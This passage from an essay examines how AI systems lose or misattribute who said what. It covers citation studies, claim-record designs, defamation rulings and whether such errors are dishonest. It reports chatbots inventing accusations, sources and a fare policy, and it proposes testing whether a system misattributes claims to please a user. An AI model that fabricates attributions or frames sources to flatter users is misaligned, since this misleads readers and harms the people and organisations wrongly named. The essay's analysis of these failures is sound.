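| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 35 of 426 (8.2%) | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 56 of 420 (13.3%) | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 70 of 446 (15.7%) | 66 of 70 |

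The four larger models cited a passage for nearly every claim from memory, even though no passage still contained the figure they gave.

The rates depend on how far the false figure is from the true one. When the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years, the 14-billion-parameter model relied on memory 8.5% of the time. When they moved them by 120 to 200 years, it did so 17.6% of the time. These aren't rates for ordinary use, because a model that rejects an implausible date might have used the same passage if nobody had altered it. They do show that a citation is weak evidence of where a claim came from.

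The same model did better in about a quarter of its records, where it gave the figure from the passage, added the one it recalled, and flagged that the source looked wrong. These answers kept the source's claim separate from the model's own, as a report of someone's statement should.

Abbas and colleagues also tried the usual automatic check, in which a second model judges whether a passage supports a claim. It did about as well as guessing at telling which claims came from memory and which were based on the passages, scoring between 0.45 and 0.55 where guessing scores 0.5. They explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it has written. This is plausible in ordinary use, but it can't fully explain their own result, because they had removed the original figure from every passage. All 35 of the 7-billion-parameter model's claims from memory cited passages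 with a different figure, yet the checker rated them no worse than claims based on the passages. It apparently misses a wrong number in a sentence that otherwise matches, so it seems unlikely to catch "the agency" in place of "the agency's deputy director".

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern in *The Attribution Blind Spot*. If a model answers "Paris" both with and without a passage that names Paris, the answer can't show whether the passage had any influence. Replacing the passage with one that names Rome makes it conflict with the model's memory. On 120 such questions, Llama-3.1-8B followed the passage 75 times, answered from memory 37 times and gave another answer 8 times. On a second, larger set of questions, it followed the passage 94% of the time, and a Qwen model did so 93% of the time. How far a model relies on its sources evidently varies a lot with the questions.

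The researchers also tried to change the model's choice. On the first set of questions, how much a conflicting passage changed the model's internal state predicted very well whether the model would follow the passage or its memory. But an adjustment based on size alone changed none of 110 answers, while an equally strong one in a particular direction switched 24 of them from memory to the passage. So a tool that detects reliance on memory won't necessarily help correct it.

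None of the three studies tested models on what people had said. A model might report that a minister opposed a tax because it learned this in training, but cite a recent interview in which she avoids the question. A model that always followed its passages could still turn "she said that the limit is too high" into "the limit is too high".

### Tying each claim to a quotation

The system in *Attributable by Construction* is designed so that every sentence in a summary leads back to specific words in a source. It works in five steps:

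1. A language model breaks each document into single claims and copies out the exact words behind each one. Ordinary software then finds those words in the document, and drops the claim if it can't.
2. The software groups claims that mean the same thing and flags pairs that conflict.
3. It selects the most important groups.
4. A language model writes the summary from these groups and must end every sentence with their labels.
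5. A checking model compares each sentence with the quoted words, and the system repairs or deletes sentences that fail.

The guarantee is only that each sentence points to some real text. Whether the text supports the sentence still depends on the models.

In the drug recall case, the system stores both the company's statement blaming a supplier and the investigators' finding against the company's own plant. Its classifier rates the two as contradictory, with a score of 0.91 out of 1. They don't strictly contradict each other, because the company could have said this and been wrong. The classifier seems to have ignored the words "the company said". The contradiction rating was still useful here because readers need both explanations. But if the checking model ignored the same words, it would accept "The impurity came from a supplier" as supported by the company's statement, and the last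 step wouldn't catch the attribution loss.

The system presented both sides of 61% of conflicts in 245 groups of news stories chosen for their disagreements, compared with 18% when a language model summarized the stories directly. It attributed each side to its source with 73% accuracy. But a "source" here is a document, so a summary could get full credit for the statement that one news story blames a supplier and another blames the plant, even though the disagreement is between the company and the investigators, not the two newspapers.

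People also checked the new system's claims faster, in 9 seconds each instead of 31. Most of the speedup came from shorter citations, since people needed 14 seconds per claim with a rival system that also cites short stretches of text. The new system cites an average of 22 tokens per claim, or about 16 words, which leaves little room for a name, a job title and a disclaimer. The researchers released about 320,000 of their claim records. Each record contains the claim, its position in the document and its group. It has no field for who made the claim or in what role, so that information appears only if the claim's own wording includes it.

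A simpler way to stay close to a source is to pick out whole sentences and then paraphrase them. B, Conroy and colleagues (2025), in *Where did you get that?*, tried this for analysts, who can't report anything without knowing where it came from. Using GPT-3.5 in 2023, they found that people could trace the paraphrased extracts to supporting sentences more often than they could trace ordinary summaries. The comparison favoured the extracts, because their supporting sentences came from a selection of only about five. Still, when the software copies a whole sentence, it keeps any attribution in it, such as "she said", though the paraphrase may then drop it.

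### Checking after writing

Checks work best when software can settle the question without judging meaning. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses that ten AI models and research agents cited had probably never existed. They then gave three models a tool that tests whether an address works. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model called the same tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had rejected.

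This is an improvement, but it doesn't ensure that the speaker is identified correctly, because a working link can lead to a page that quotes somebody else.

Checks on meaning have a mixed record. *Attributable by Construction* reports that applying its final step to ordinary AI summaries raised the share of citations that supported their sentences only from 59% to 64%. The summaries also lost much of their content, with coverage falling from 0.66 to 0.49 out of 1. On the system's own unchecked summaries, the same step raised the share from 77% to 84% with almost no loss of content. A failed sentence is much easier to repair when the software already has a list of claims with their quotations.

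A developer could add a check for speakers by asking a second model who made each claim in the source and for whom, and comparing its reply with the answer. The second model would make mistakes too, as most models did when Ramnath and colleagues asked them to find opinions reported as facts. Abbas and colleagues give a rule for deciding whether an imperfect check is worth acting on. If missing an error costs c times as much as raising a false alarm, flagging pays only when

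share of flags that are correct > 1 / (1 + c)

If false alarms and missed errors are equally harmful, a check is worthwhile only when more than half its flags are correct. At best, 45% of the flags from their own detector for claims from memory were correct. For capacity errors, the harms are probably unequal. A false alarm makes somebody reread a paragraph, while a missed error can make readers believe in a policy that doesn't exist. If a missed error is four times as harmful, a check is worthwhile once more than a fifth of its flags are correct.

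### Asking for the speaker in the prompt

The easiest remedy is an instruction such as "For every claim that a source attributes to someone, give the person's name and role, and say whether they were speaking for an organization. If the passages don't show this, say so." Apparently nobody has published a test of such a prompt.

A single instruction not to check facts made the models in Nguyen and Salim's study much better at confirming users' beliefs, which is some reason for optimism. But models don't always follow instructions about sources. Van Dort and Heuss instructed the model never to cite information it hadn't taken from the document, and the model still produced some citations to irrelevant documents. Prompts can also have side effects. When Abbas and colleagues added four worked examples to a prompt that had none, the share of claims from memory rose from 5.4% to 12.6%.

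The last sentence of the suggested instruction is important because a model that must always name a role may invent one. Similarly, when users asked Gemini for broadcasters' articles, it credited those broadcasters with claims nobody could check. No instruction can recover a disclaimer if the system didn't fetch it.

### A claim record for the harbour

A more thorough remedy is to store the missing details with each claim before anyone asks a question. Here are two records for the harbour case, with invented dates:

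| Field | The deputy director's remark | The agency's position |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | The deputy director, by name | No individual; the agency published it |
| Role | Deputy director, as a podcast guest | The agency itself |
| Authority | None claimed: "Speaking for myself" | Statement on the official website |
| Wording | Direct quotation: "The limit is too high" | Paraphrase: the limit is safe and under review |
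| Outlet | A podcast, as reported by a newspaper | The agency's website |
| Date | Podcast on 3 May, story on 4 May | Page dated 10 January, still online on 6 May |

Each entry should quote the words in the document that support it, so that software can confirm they are there. If there are no such words, the entry should be "unknown". The program that writes the answer can then follow a rule, such as using "the agency says" only when the authority field contains evidence for it. From these records it could write, "On a podcast in May, the agency's deputy director said, speaking for herself, that the speed limit is too high. The agency's website describes the limit as safe and under review."

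Records would also fix the problem with the staff paper. The software would read the whole paper once, find the notice on page 1, and copy it into the record of every claim, including the estimate on page 14.

Nobody seems to have tested records with these fields, but *Attributable by Construction* gives an idea of the money and time they would require. Producing a summary with its simpler records was about eight times as expensive as producing one directly, and took 75 seconds instead of 10. The records saved a person 22 seconds per claim, so the system saved time overall once somebody checked three claims. It extracted about 20 claims from a typical news story of 430 words. An archive of a million stories would need some 20 million records, and if 12% contained a wrong name, time or place, 2.4 million would be faulty. A reader or a program might rely on a neatly filled-in field more than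 is justified.

A newspaper or ministry could create the records once and reuse them for everyone who asks about its documents. A chatbot that fetches unfamiliar web pages would have to create them while the user waits. It could save time by creating only one record per document, with the author, the publisher and any disclaimer, and attaching it to each passage. One record would be enough for the staff paper, but not for a news story that quotes six people.

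The authority field will cause the most trouble. The words that indicate someone's capacity are often far from the remark, and whether the deputy director may announce positions on speed limits depends on rules that the agency may never have published. If a press officer misstates the message, the record can show what the officer said and what the officer's job is, but not whether the statement commits the agency. Philosophers disagree about whether it does. The field would also need to allow for someone speaking in two roles at once.

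Records also go out of date. If the agency later adopts its deputy director's view, the software will keep using the old record of the agency's position until somebody fetches the new announcement and links it to the old one.

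## Whether a misattributed report is false, misleading or dishonest

If the harbour speed limit really is too high, an AI answer that credits this opinion to the agency instead of its deputy director still tells the user something true about the limit. It is therefore tempting to treat the wrong attribution as a minor slip, like a misspelled name. The following argument tries to show that it is more serious:

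1. When an AI answer states something plainly, it presents it as true.
2. "S says that p" and "p" can differ in truth, so one can be true when the other is false.
3. An answer that names the wrong principal makes a false statement about that principal.
4. The capacity in which people speak affects how much their statements prove and whom they bind.

Conclusion: attribution loss, misattribution and capacity errors make an answer untruthful even when p is true.

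In the harbour case, p is "the limit is too high":

| The answer | If the limit is too high | If the limit is not too high |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution right: "The deputy director, speaking for herself, said that the limit is too high" | True | True |
| Attribution lost: "The limit is too high" | True | False |
| Attribution wrong: "The agency says that the limit is too high" | False | False |

It is correct to call a misattributed report false when it names the wrong speaker, but not always when it leaves the speaker out. Suppose someone says that a limit is too high, and an AI system reports this as "The limit is too high." The report is unfaithful to its source, but it is true if the limit is too high.

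A system that relied only on one official's opinion was lucky to be right, though. Suppose it reports 100 opinions, 80 of which are correct. If it attributes each opinion to the right speaker, all 100 sentences are true, but if it states the opinions as fact, 20 are false. If it drops the speakers from both sides of a dispute, it will almost certainly state a falsehood, since the deputy director and her agency can hardly both be right about the limit. So omitting the speaker doesn't always produce a falsehood, but a system that does it often will state many.

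### Whether AI systems assert anything

Some philosophers would object to premise 1 because they doubt that AI systems can assert anything. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for assertion. The system's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. They argue that a model trained only to continue text fails the first requirement. A model trained further for accuracy may meet the first, but it still fails the second. Users can complain to a chatbot about a wrong answer, but it has no reputation of its own to lose as a person does.

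Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, think there are good reasons both for and against saying that chatbots assert. They consider how assertion develops, and propose an intermediate category, "proto-assertion", for what chatbots do. They reject the idea that a chatbot is only a proxy, speaking for somebody else. They also reject fictionalism, the view that people who talk to chatbots are engaged in a kind of make-believe. Mallory (2023) defends that view in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*.

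The answer depends partly on what assertion is. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) divides theories of assertion into those that define it by its norms, its effects, its causes or the commitments that go with it. Readers come to believe an AI's answers, so those answers clearly have one of the usual effects of assertion. It is much less clear that they have the usual causes, such as a belief and an intention to share it.

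The argument doesn't depend on this, because a sentence can be false even if nobody asserts it. If a machine prints a tide table that puts high water at noon when it is at three, the table is wrong, and a captain who relies on it may run aground. Mallory draws a related connection between chatbots and how we learn from scientific instruments. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) quotes someone asking why an airport loudspeaker announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. The paper argues that language models can't pass on knowledge by giving their word, but passengers who go to the wrong gate because of a computer's announcement have still received false information.

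Theories of assertion matter more when we ask who is responsible for a statement. Butlin and Viebahn point out that people can use AI systems to generate proxy assertions. If the harbour agency's press office has a model draft a statement, then approves and publishes it, the agency has made that statement whether or not the model can assert anything.

### Whether readers take the answers as fact

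Premise 1 might also fail if readers know that chatbots make mistakes and so discount what they read. OpenAI won a defamation case partly on this ground. In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit. It replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of defrauding and embezzling from the Second Amendment Foundation. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit, so ChatGPT had attributed an accusation to a legal document that didn't contain it.

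Lambert (2025), in *Defamation in the AI Age*, explains the three grounds on which a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* in May 2025:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT repeatedly warned users that it could be wrong, and the answer itself contained contradictions and other red flags. Riehl did not believe it, and confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false.
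- Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault, either through negligence or through the recklessness that public figures have to prove.
- He could not recover damages, since he admitted that the answer had done him no harm.

The answer was still false. The judge's first ground was about how a sceptical journalist would have read it, and a reader's doubts don't change what a sentence means. Lambert also notes that the ruling is one trial court's view of unusual facts, and leaves open what happens if the reader believes the answer or the company has received a complaint.

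Lawyers also drop attributions. In *When ChatGPT Lies*, Pope and Levine-Patton (2026) write that ChatGPT told a user that Walters "had embezzled funds". According to Lambert, ChatGPT said only that he had been accused of it.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), by contrast, a company was held responsible for what its chatbot said. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes how Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could pay full fare and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, but the airline had no such policy. When he claimed the discount, Air Canada refused and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason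 why Moffatt should know which part of the airline's website to believe.

The two cases are more consistent than they first appear. Air Canada's chatbot was answering a question about the airline's fares on the airline's own website. That is close to a spokesperson's job, and customers could reasonably take its answers as the airline's position. Riehl, by contrast, had no reason to think OpenAI was accusing Walters of anything.

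Search engines are harder to classify, and courts reached different results about them in 2026. In May, a regional court in Munich ruled on two of Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results (LG München I, 2026). The summaries linked a publisher to scams and subscription traps, and they connected it with other companies, which none of the cited pages did. The first source they cited, an article by a law firm, didn't mention the publisher. A reader who trusted the citation would therefore also have believed, falsely, that the law firm had warned people about the publisher.

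Google argued that the links showed users where the content came from, and that users know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the overviews made sense on their own and gave no hint that they might be unreliable, so users normally had no reason to check them. It added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to follow all the links. It therefore treated the overviews as Google's own statements. The ruling is an interim injunction, and *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google said it would appeal.

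Four days later a Berlin court took a different view of AI Overviews that mentioned cheap imitations of branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two rulings, explains that the Berlin court thought users would see the text as a search result, not as Google's own communication. Each statement linked to a matching result, and the text mostly kept to what those results contained. The rulings don't directly contradict each other, because the Berlin case was about trademarks and raised different legal issues. But the comparison suggests that a summary is easier to present as a report of what others say if it stays close to its sources.

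Higher courts may soon settle some of this. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* lists related rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, and the Hamm ruling can be appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck continue a defamation suit over 22 statements by Google's AI tools, but did not find Google liable (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). Google had relied on *Walters* and on its own warnings to users. The judge answered that the Georgia court in *Walters* had ruled after seeing evidence of which warnings the reader saw, and that she did not yet have such evidence.

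Warnings aren't a good reason to reject premise 1, though they may excuse a company from paying damages. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to the sentence about the agency and to the correct one about the deputy director, so it can't help a reader tell them apart. Readers also seem to trust AI systems too much. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, call this a "credibility excess", in which people treat language models as if they were speakers and as more authoritative than they are, even though nobody can hold a model accountable as a speaker.

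### Short summaries and missing speakers

Premise 2 is hard to deny logically, since people say false things every day. A critic could still argue that it doesn't matter in practice, because summaries have to be short and readers can tell from context who is speaking.

Brevity is a weak excuse for leaving out the speaker. "She thinks the limit is too high" is only two words longer than "The limit is too high", and one attribution can cover a whole paragraph, as in "The deputy director, speaking for herself, made several criticisms." If there is no room to name the speaker, the system can leave out the claim.

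Context is a better defence. If a user asks, "What did the deputy director say on the podcast?", and the system replies, "The limit is too high, and the harbour needs more patrol boats," nobody will think the system is giving its own opinion. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, similarly says that explaining what a religious teaching means to believers doesn't imply endorsing it, because the context makes the framework clear.

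But readers often infer the wrong speaker from the context. If a user pastes in the newspaper story and asks for a summary, "The limit is too high" means roughly "According to this story, the limit is too high." A reader could fairly conclude that the newspaper takes that position, which it doesn't. Attribution loss has then become misattribution, and the answer misinforms the reader even if the limit is too high. The context also disappears when the user copies the sentence into an email.

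### When repeating a claim counts as making it

Defamation law seems to conflict with premise 2, since it often treats "S says that p" much like "p". Under the repetition rule in English law, a newspaper that prints a false accusation can't escape liability just by adding "we have been told that". American law has a similar rule for republishers of defamatory statements. Pope and Levine-Patton ask whether Riehl could have been liable as a republisher if he had passed on ChatGPT's answer without checking it.

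The rule exists because repeating an accusation can do as much harm as making it. If the deputy director says that a ferry company bribes inspectors, the sentence "The deputy director said that the ferry company bribes inspectors" is true, but it could still ruin an innocent company. This is consistent with premise 2, which is about truth, not harm. A system can therefore attribute an accusation perfectly and still have a good reason not to repeat it.

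Some courts make an exception called neutral reportage. It comes from *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977), in which scientists sued over a New York Times article reporting that the society, a bird conservation group, had accused them of being paid to lie about pesticides. A US appeals court held that a newspaper may accurately and neutrally report serious charges that a responsible, prominent organization makes against public figures, even if the reporter doubts them. The public has an interest in knowing that such an organization made the charge. Many American courts have not adopted the exception, and Pennsylvania's highest court rejected it in 2004. In England, the Defamation Act 2013 gives some protection to accurate and impartial accounts of a dispute.

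An AI company relying on this exception would need to get attributions right. If an answer drops the society's name, it asserts the charge instead of reporting it. If it credits the charge to the wrong organization, the report is inaccurate. Getting the speaker's capacity wrong would matter too, because the exception in *Edwards* covers an organization's charges, not one employee's private suspicion. The Munich overviews would also have had trouble qualifying as neutral, since each began by answering the user's search with "Yes". The court mentioned this as one sign that Google was making its own statement and not only passing on search results.

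### What a wrong name does to the person named

Premise 3 needs a small correction. Naming the wrong principal *normally* results in a false statement about that principal, but the statement could be true by accident. If the agency had announced last week that the limit is too high, "The agency says that the limit is too high" would be true, even if the system had based it only on the podcast.

The opposite capacity error, as in "One official thinks the limit is safe", can mislead readers even though the sentence is true. A test that only checks whether each sentence is true would miss it.

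A report of an accusation can also be false because nobody made the accusation. About nine of the 22 statements in Starbuck's lawsuit are at least partly of this kind, including one that at least eight women had accused him of sexual misconduct. He says the AI tools made up these accusations and the sources cited for them, and Google did not argue that the statements were true. Words like "accused of" are cautious in an honest report, but here they made invented accusations look like something real people had said.

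A wrong attribution can harm the person or organization credited with the claim. In *Masson v. New Yorker*, the libel case about altered quotations, the man who sued was the one the quotations were attributed to. News organizations face a similar risk from AI summaries. *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* (Ponsford, 2025) reports a BBC survey of 2,000 people in the UK, in which 35% agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news.

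People's views on this seem to depend on how the survey describes it. Only 23% said that news providers should be responsible for content associated with their name, even when AI summarization caused the error. Another 36% said that AI providers should ensure the quality of the answers, and 31% said that the government or regulators should set the rules. The survey measured opinions about responsibility, so it can't show how many people would stop trusting an outlet after reading a wrong answer. Still, a newspaper could lose readers over an opinion it never held, and it can't correct the misattribution on its own website.

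### Why capacity matters if the claim is true

The misattributed report "The agency says that the limit is too high" is false even if it misleads nobody in any way that matters, so the argument could do without premise 4. Premise 4 explains why the falsehood is usually important. It is meant to answer someone planning a ferry timetable, who might object that it only matters whether the limit is too high, not who said so or in what role.

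Users often want to know what an organization has committed to. Moffatt wanted to know whether Air Canada would give him a discount, which depended on the airline's policy. If a stranger on a travel forum had given him the same advice, the airline would have owed him nothing.

Capacity also affects how far a statement should change a reader's mind. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (how likely the statement is if p is true ÷ how likely it is if p is false)

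Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the limit is too high. To use invented numbers, an official might be twice as likely to hold that opinion if it is true as if it is false, and an agency that has reviewed accident records might be nine times as likely to reach that conclusion. The reader should then be about 67% confident after hearing the official's personal opinion and 90% confident after hearing the agency's conclusion. Reporting such opinions as the agency's conclusions therefore leaves readers 90% confident in claims that are right only about two times in three.

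The objector has a point when p is true, because the mistaken answer moves the reader closer to the truth about the limit. But the system couldn't have verified p when it wrote the answer. It would have made the same mistake if the deputy director had been wrong, and the reader would then have become more confident in a falsehood.

### When an error is dishonest

So far the argument has been about truthfulness, not honesty. In "Truthful AI" (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues distinguish the two, partly because truthfulness is easier to check. A tester can compare a statement with the facts without knowing what, if anything, the system believes.

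Anthropic's constitution says that Claude should basically never lie or actively deceive anyone, including by deliberately creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, said that by default models should not mislead users by making intentionally untrue statements or deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding.

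Both rules depend on intention, so a system breaks both if it knowingly credits the agency to make the story more dramatic, but neither if it does so by mistake. "The agency's deputy director said that the limit is too high" would also be dishonest if the system chose that wording to make readers think the agency agreed, even though every word is true. A system could innocently write the same sentence to be brief, so the words alone don't show whether it is honest.

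A tester could ask the system in a separate conversation whether the deputy director was speaking for the agency. If the system says no, it can evidently work out her role, but it may have failed to do so while summarizing. Errors that favored somebody's interests would be more suspicious. To check for them, the tester could give the system the same documents twice, once with a user who says they want the limit lowered and once with a user who says they want it kept. If the system credits the agency with the criticism only when the user would like to hear it, simple confusion is a poor explanation. Apparently nobody has run this test on capacity errors.

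Asking a chatbot about its own motives isn't a reliable way to learn them. Starbuck says that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams did not dismiss this, because at that early stage she had to consider only whether it was possible. But a chatbot that makes up accusations can also make up an admission. Reporting it as "Google admitted bias" would be a capacity error, since nobody at Google is known to have said so. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) avoids this error by calling it an allegation that Starbuck "said he got from the chatbot itself".

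### Known errors that nobody corrects

A chatbot normally starts each conversation without knowing which mistakes it made in earlier ones, but its developer can collect complaints and test results. So if a known pattern of errors becomes a failure of honesty, it will usually be the developer's failure.

A seller isn't dishonest just because it knows that its product makes some mistakes. An encyclopedia publisher knows that some entries must be wrong, but not which ones, and it can sincerely sell the book as reliable. Its position changes if readers point out that a particular entry is false and it reprints the entry anyway.

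AI developers are often somewhere in between. They may know that a certain kind of sentence is often wrong without knowing about each instance. Evans and colleagues suggest a useful standard, which is that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that they should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false. Negligence is less serious than dishonesty. I would call a developer dishonest if it knows about a specific pattern of error, could fix it or warn users about it, and still tells them that its system's answers report sources accurately, because it then has good reason to think that what it is telling them is false.

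The court cases contain similar ideas. In *Walters*, the judge thought OpenAI's warnings and its great efforts to reduce errors counted against recklessness. Adams notes that refusing to retract a false statement can support an inference of "actual malice", the legal term for the knowledge or recklessness that Masson also had to prove. Google's legal department received letters from Starbuck on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the earliest of the 22 statements, which dates from 14 August. Adams had not seen the letters, but thought they might have identified the same falsehoods and the people responsible might have done nothing.

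She also explains that Starbuck will eventually have to prove that the people at Google responsible for the statements had this state of mind. Showing that somebody in the company had heard of the problem won't be enough. That rule is sensible for damages, but it could reward a company for keeping complaints from its engineers, just as the executive in Hyska's example keeps a spokeswoman ignorant. When we judge a company's honesty, though, we can count deliberate ignorance against it.

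The Munich court didn't need to decide what anyone at Google knew, because a German court can order a company to stop making a statement without finding it at fault. According to the court, the publisher wrote to Google on 2 February 2026, and Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and pointed to an online form, which the publisher filled in. On 10 February a similar overview appeared, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The court observed that Google could have compared the overview with the pages it cited, without contacting anybody, but hadn't done so even after the complaint. Google's later overviews did warn users not to confuse the publisher with the other companies.

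The court also worried that if Google were not responsible for the accusation, nobody would be. The publisher couldn't sue the websites the overview cited, because they had never made the accusation. The same problem can arise with any misattributed claim. The agency can't retract a statement it never made, and the deputy director can't retract one on its behalf, so only the company that runs the AI system can correct the answer.
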